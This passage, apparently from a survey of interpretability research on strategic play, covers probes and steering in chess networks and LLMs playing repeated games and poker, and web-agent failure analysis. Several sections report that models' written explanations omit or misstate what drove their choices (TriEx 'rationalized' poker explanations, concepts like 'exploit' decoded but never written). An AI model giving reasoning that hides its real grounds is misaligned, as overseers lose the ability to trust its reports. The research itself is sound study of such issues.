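An agent that cooperates in the last round may still have a strategic reason. If it expects a near-copy of itself to make the same choice, it is effectively choosing between payoffs of 3 and 1, so it might cooperate even if punishment is impossible. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tells models how similar the other player is to them, from 0% to 100%, and measures how often they cooperate.

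Agents can also have several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, look generous and pay less tax, but who would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing a single outcome may not change such an agent's action, so their full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that would change it if guaranteed. They also show that behaviour reveals an agent's intentions if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to do better. Language models that cooperate because of a word clearly don't meet this condition, so a failed test could mean that the agent had a reason but didn't notice that it no longer applied.

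Fish and colleagues studied pricing agents that wrote plans for the next period. They restarted the simulation at many points, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war while leaving the game unchanged, and compared the agent's next price with the original. Across 3,024 such changes, prices rose on average by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount.

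This shows that a stated concern about retaliation can influence the price. It's weaker evidence that this concern kept prices high in the original runs, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. The experimenters also erased the agents' notes on what they had learned, which may have contributed to the change. As another test, a researcher could restart the simulation, force one seller to cut its price sharply, and see whether the other retaliates. The ordinary price data may not contain such a response.

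None of these tests examines the model's internals, though researchers have begun to study them, for example in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026).

### Explaining a whole system

Even if we knew each agent's reason for each move, we might not know why the system succeeded or failed. Zhu and colleagues give two arguments for this. The first is that SHAP would have to run the system with different subsets of its components, but an agent's perception, planning, reasoning and tool use depend on one another, so most subsets can't do anything useful. With four components there are 16 subsets, and if the system needs all four, 15 of them fail.

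Shapley values still exist in this case if failure counts as 0, but each component gets a quarter of the credit, regardless of which one later makes a mistake. The argument is weaker if the researcher swaps a component for a worse version instead of removing it, because the system can then still run. For example, the prisoner's dilemma can't be played with one player removed, but a researcher can still run a useful experiment by replacing that player with one that always cooperates.

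Their second argument is that the effects of a mistake can spread over time. In their hypothetical example, a mistake in perception at step $t$ affects the agent's reasoning at $t+2$ and its choice of tool at $t+4$, and finally causes a failure at $t+7$. A similar example is easy to construct in the repeated game. If a tit-for-tat agent playing against Grim Trigger wrongly records a defection in round 3, it defects in round 4, and the opponent defects from round 5 on. A heatmap of the agent's defection in round 10 correctly highlights the opponent's move in round 9. The mistake in round 3 caused all the later defections but gets no score, because tit-for-tat looks only at the last move. Correcting the record in round 3 and replaying the game would reveal the mistake.

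Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that interpretability research on a network's internal mechanisms explains models, but systems are what act in the world. They add that a system of several agents, like a flock of birds or a market, may have properties that are hard to see in any one agent.

If two players both play tit-for-tat, they cooperate forever and earn 3 points per round. If one of them defects in the first round and then plays tit-for-tat, they take turns defecting and average 2.5. In both games, the heatmap for every move from the second round on puts all the weight on the opponent's last move. The difference in payoff comes from the first move, which no heatmap highlights after the second round.

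Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a much larger effect when they paired different models. Any two of the three larger models cooperated in every round when they answered without reasoning first. When one of them played Llama 3 8B, both soon defected almost all the time. The larger model's weights were the same in both pairings, so nobody could predict the outcome from an explanation of that model alone. In a game this small, the two models' complete strategies would be enough to predict the outcome, but a heatmap shows only a small part of one strategy.

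## How strategic beliefs and plans have been studied in game-playing models and language-model agents

When the planner and the imitator both play Grim Trigger, a researcher has to look inside the network for the prediction that only the planner makes to tell them apart. Researchers have done something similar in chess, where they can write down a plan as a sequence of moves before looking for it.

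### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass, computes later moves or only recognises patterns that tend to go with good moves. The network is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 heads, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

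Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles that each have one winning move. They discarded those that a weaker version of the network could solve and those that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

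For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position, for example by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed the full network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then used activation patching, which meant running the network on the original position while replacing the activations (its internal numbers) on one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the network needs the information on that square, the patch should lower the probability of the winning move.

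In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares averaged 0.55. So the network's choice depended on information stored at h4 before any rook had moved there.

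Jenner and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 weights in its attention map was the one from the first move's landing square to the third move's. The head therefore seemed to carry information about the third move back to the first move's landing square, where the network uses it. When they tested this by setting that single weight to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

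They also looked at attention maps and found 78 heads whose weights follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. For each puzzle, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and stopped them from reading the square where that piece lands. This should hide the consequences of the move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect.

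Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a quantity from a model's activations. They modelled it on an attention score:

$$p(t_3=y)=\mathrm{softmax}_y\big((Uh_y)\cdot(Vh_{t_1})+c\big)$$

Here $h_y$ holds the activations at square $y$, $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the squares where the first and third moves land, and the probe learns $U$, $V$ and $c$. The probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The patching shows that the network uses the information about the third move that the probe found in its activations.

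This is much better evidence of a plan than a saliency map of the same position. But Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solves and followed one line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found look-ahead as far as the seventh move and some evidence that the network considers several branches. Head 12 in layer 12 was the most important for one type of puzzle but mattered less for the others. For two types, patching any single head had no strong effect.

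### A correct plan that the network doesn't follow

Even if a network computes the right plan, its output may not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a version of the logit lens to decode the move that the same network ranked highest after each layer. In 8,648 hard puzzles, some intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output was a different move.

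The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, which the network failed to solve. Setting the same attention weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. A researcher who had found only the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted that the network would play the winning move.

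The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safe play. They computed the direction in activation space that most increases the network's preference for moves that reduce the opponent's threats. They then used activation steering, which changes activations along a chosen direction, to push the activations in layer 13 the opposite way. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Steering in random directions helped far less.

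This supports their explanation, but the steering must have done more than remove an override. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network newly solved 519 and failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had previously got right, where the last layers had no correct answer to override. The steering may have made the network more willing to sacrifice, which is often the right idea in a puzzle.

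### Reading a language model's beliefs about its opponent

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, applied probes and steering to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game with hidden information:

- **Repeated matrix games.** The model and its opponent each choose A or B in every round. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model doesn't know.
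- **Generalized Kuhn Poker.** Three players each receive one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among the players who haven't folded wins.
- **The Chameleon.** Every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

Sobotka and colleagues define a model's internal belief as the most accurate information about a hidden quantity that a linear probe can read from its activations just before it acts. They trained the probes on games with known answers, tested them on other games, and also asked the models directly. The probes did better than the models' own answers in four of five tests, those for the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card, the identity of the chameleon, and the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. The models'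 answers were better for the secret word, where an ordinary probe wasn't practical and the researchers used a cruder method.

The probe results don't show that the models had better estimates than the ones they output. The probes were trained on many games with correct answers, which the models were not given. A probe can also do the calculation itself. If the activations only store the opponent's past moves, a linear probe can add them up to estimate how often the opponent plays A.

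Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the probes were detecting something the model had inferred by training the same kind of predictor on the raw information in the prompt. This predictor identified the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so the probe's success there is weak evidence that the model had inferred anything. But it stayed near chance for the Nash equilibrium, which means the network had done some of the computation needed to identify it.

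They also tested whether the beliefs change correctly as the game goes on. Suppose the opponent is one of two types, and type $z$ plays action $a$ with probability $\pi_z(a)$. After the opponent plays $a$, the log odds of type 1 against type 2 should change by

$$\Lambda=\log\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_2(a)}$$

If the first type plays A 80% of the time and the second 40%, seeing an A should add 0.69 to the log-odds that the opponent is the first type. In early rounds of the matrix games, the beliefs decoded from Llama changed by about the right amount, but later they changed too little. The correlation between actual and correct changes fell below half its initial value by round 10. The opponent's first and latest moves were also the easiest to decode from Llama's activations, and the middle ones were the hardest.

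Accuracy also depended on how much the model had to work out. When the two types differed only in how often they played each action, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type's strategy also depended on whether a round was "blue" or "red", accuracy fell below 65%. When the model had to derive each type's strategy from its payoffs, accuracy was sometimes close to chance.

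Yet the larger models chose the best response most often in this last version, where the opponent's type was hardest to decode. They may have based their choices on the payoffs and the opponent's past moves without working out the type. If so, explaining those choices by the opponent's type would be wrong, even if a probe could decode the type perfectly.

### From belief to action

To test whether the models use these beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations, to shift the encoded belief towards a different opponent strategy. They then checked whether the model's action probabilities moved closer to those in games where the opponent really had that strategy. The probabilities moved closer in about 70% of trials in matrix games, where chance is 50%, but in only about 50% for gpt-oss in poker. Steering towards a different secret word in The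 Chameleon also did no better than chance, although that test used the cruder method.

Sobotka and colleagues leave open two possible explanations for a weak effect. The model may hold the belief but use it badly, or the probe's direction may be only part of what the model uses. For example, a tit-for-tat agent might store the whole history, so a probe could read how often its opponent has defected. Steering along that direction would have no effect, because the agent acts only on the last move.

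They also calculated how much the models would have earned in the matrix games by playing the best response to the decoded belief. In about 95% of games, this was more than the models actually earned. A model usually gives some probability to both actions, so always choosing the better one earns more than the model did, even if only slightly. The 95% therefore mostly measures how often the decoded belief points to the better action.

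The size of the gain is more informative. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama scored 34.4, and the best response to its decoded belief would have scored about 97.5. The conclusion also held when the researchers counted only each model's most likely action.

I doubt that all of this gap comes from failing to use a belief. The payoffs were random, so in about half of such games one action gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, and the model can choose it without any belief about the opponent. B is such an action in the sample prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print. In that prompt they also tell the model that players may adapt their strategies, which wasn't true of these opponents, so a model could reasonably have given up some payoff to influence later rounds.

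The models also had a bias towards the letter A. When A was the best response, Llama and the other models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they gave B much less when B was best. Swapping the labels showed that the bias followed the letter, not the order of the options. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices a lot and reduced this bias, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer closed model, the gap between stated beliefs and play mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

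### How a wrong belief lasts

The models in these matrix games had to answer with a single letter. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* instead examines a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons in writing before each move. The model played 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, each 30 rounds long, against five fixed strategies. After every sentence of its reasoning, the researchers interrupted it, asked which strategy the opponent was using and what it would do, and recorded the probability of each answer.

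The table compares the results before the first sentence and after the last one. Game theory determines the best action for each round.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before → after | Probability of the best action, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim Trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
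| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning helped against four opponents but halved the probability of the best action against tit-for-tat. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning. In one round, the probability of tit-for-tat was close to 1 until the model reread an old defection in the history, then fell to almost zero within a few sentences.

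The error also reinforces itself. If the model misclassifies a tit-for-tat opponent as one that always defects, and defects as a result, the opponent defects in reply and the history looks even more like constant defection. The model's average probability for tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

The prompt included only the last ten rounds, so a wrong answer isn't always a reasoning mistake. Tit-for-tat, Grim Trigger and constant defection all leave the same record after ten rounds of mutual defection. The model could have found out more by cooperating once. It would have lost one point, and a tit-for-tat opponent would have cooperated in the next round.

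The figure for Grim Trigger is also misleading. Once the model defects, Grim Trigger defects in every later round, and defecting is the best reply. The figure therefore counts the model's defections in those rounds as good play, even though its own earlier defection ended cooperation.

Within a round, the model usually settled on an answer about the opponent's strategy before it settled on an action. That answer stopped changing 29% of the way through the reasoning against constant defection and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat, while the action typically stayed open until 98%. This order fits with the belief guiding the action but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't change the belief to see whether the action followed. Asking about the opponent may also prompt the model to work out an answer it wouldn't otherwise have used, especially since the game prompt never names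 the possible strategies.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

The same study gives some evidence that written reasoning is incomplete. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens, which uses gradients to estimate which words a model's activations make it more likely to write, now or later. In one round against tit-for-tat, the lens ranked "exploit" highly 605 tokens before the model first wrote the word. In 70.6% of rounds, words about punishment and retaliation appeared among the lens's top 20 candidates but never in the written reasoning. The same was true of words about exploitation in 73.9% of rounds.

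I wouldn't conclude that fear of punishment secretly drove the model in most rounds. The lens produces 20 candidates for every token, so a long text has many chances to match one of a dozen related words. When the researchers divided each reasoning text into 40 parts, punishment words appeared in 70.4% of the parts against tit-for-tat and 59.4% against an opponent that always cooperates. The higher rate fits tit-for-tat, which punishes defection, but the words are common even against an opponent that never does. The researchers propose a future experiment that removes such concepts from the activations, which would test whether they affect the model's behavior.

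Planted hints provide more direct evidence. Alon and colleagues found that most ordinary explanations didn't mention the hint that had changed the answer. Strategic reasons are harder to check this way because researchers usually can't plant them.

*TriEx* compares language models' explanations with their play in poker. Six models played Texas Hold'em against one another and against rule-based players. Each model wrote an explanation before every action. It also kept a profile of each opponent, scoring traits such as aggressiveness from 0 to 1. Other language models audited 2,427 decisions and called an explanation "rationalized" if it contradicted the action or the state of the game, gave an implausible justification, or left out something important.

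The auditors put 31% of explanations in this category before the first shared cards appeared, and 61% to 65% in the later stages. The rate was also higher for high-risk actions (77%) than for the rest (38%), so the written reasons were least reliable when the decisions were hard.

But these audits measure faithfulness only indirectly. They can catch an explanation that is inconsistent with the cards, the odds or the action, but a consistent explanation might still have nothing to do with how the model chose. A second, rule-based check flagged every high-risk action, which suggests that it partly assessed the play rather than the explanation.

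To test whether the profiles mattered, the researchers changed one trait, moving a score of 0.5 to about 0.92 or 0.08, and left the rest of the prompt alone. The action changed in 26% of cases when the trait was aggressiveness and 27% when it was risk tolerance, mostly in the expected direction. The models therefore respond to a written belief about an opponent. However, the experiment required the models to write these profiles and then included them in the prompt, so it can't show that a model would form or use such beliefs by itself.

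### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

Correcting an early step and replaying the rest can show which mistake caused a later failure, but the number of runs needed grows quickly with several agents. If five agents take 20 steps each, there are 100 steps to test. Replaying each correction 20 times to allow for random variation takes 2,000 runs for one failure.

Having another language model read the record and judge what went wrong takes far less computation. In *TriEx*, auditors were right at least 94.8% of the time about whether a profile overestimated or underestimated an opponent's trait. They were much less consistent about how large the error was, with rank correlations from 0.12 to 0.72. Their accuracy about the direction of an error doesn't show that they could find the cause of a failure, because comparing a profile with an opponent's record is a simpler task.

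Looking inside the model might help, but a case study of a web agent shows how difficult this is outside a game. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B choose from a list of possible actions on live websites. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it produced an action that wasn't on the list. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't contain.

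A probe could predict these errors before the model had written anything. Given one error and one valid action, it scored the error as more likely to be an error 80% of the time. Steering along a probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors but made 7% of the valid actions invalid. In 1,000 steps with the same error rate, that would correct about 277 actions and spoil about 47.

When Aghzal and colleagues presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format, the probes became much less accurate and steering had much less effect. The direction apparently represented something about the format as well as the error.

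They also tried to trace the errors to particular components. Amplifying one feed-forward network tenfold produced invalid actions, but these were gibberish, unlike the plausible search boxes that the model normally invents. An intervention can therefore cause failures without reproducing the one the researcher wants to explain.

Replaying a run from a corrected step was also hard. Activation patching needs two runs that differ in one known way, which is easy to arrange on a chessboard but not on a live website. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs of runs by removing the model's correct choice from the list of actions. This led to an invalid action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step.

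### Using attention and gradients to choose what to test

Attention maps and gradients were still useful in several of these studies. The chess network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so setting each one to zero in turn would take about 1.5 million runs per puzzle. Jenner and colleagues needed only one patched run for each of the 360 heads to find the important one. They then used its attention map to choose which weight to test and to design their probe. Sandmann and colleagues found their steering direction with a gradient, the same calculation that produces a saliency map, but applied it to internal activations and a chosen concept instead of the input.

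This approach worked less well in the web study. Aghzal and colleagues compared attention in valid and invalid actions, which led them to layer 22. Their best component intervention amplified every head in that layer and halved the output of three feed-forward networks, but it corrected only 8.9% of the errors.

A low score isn't a good reason to skip a test either. When Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the list of actions, the web agent often still chose correctly if it had used the same item in an earlier step, because it could recover the item from its history. In those steps, an erasure test on the list alone would give the list a low score, even though the agent might have relied on it. To find out whether it did, a researcher would have to scramble the list and the history together.
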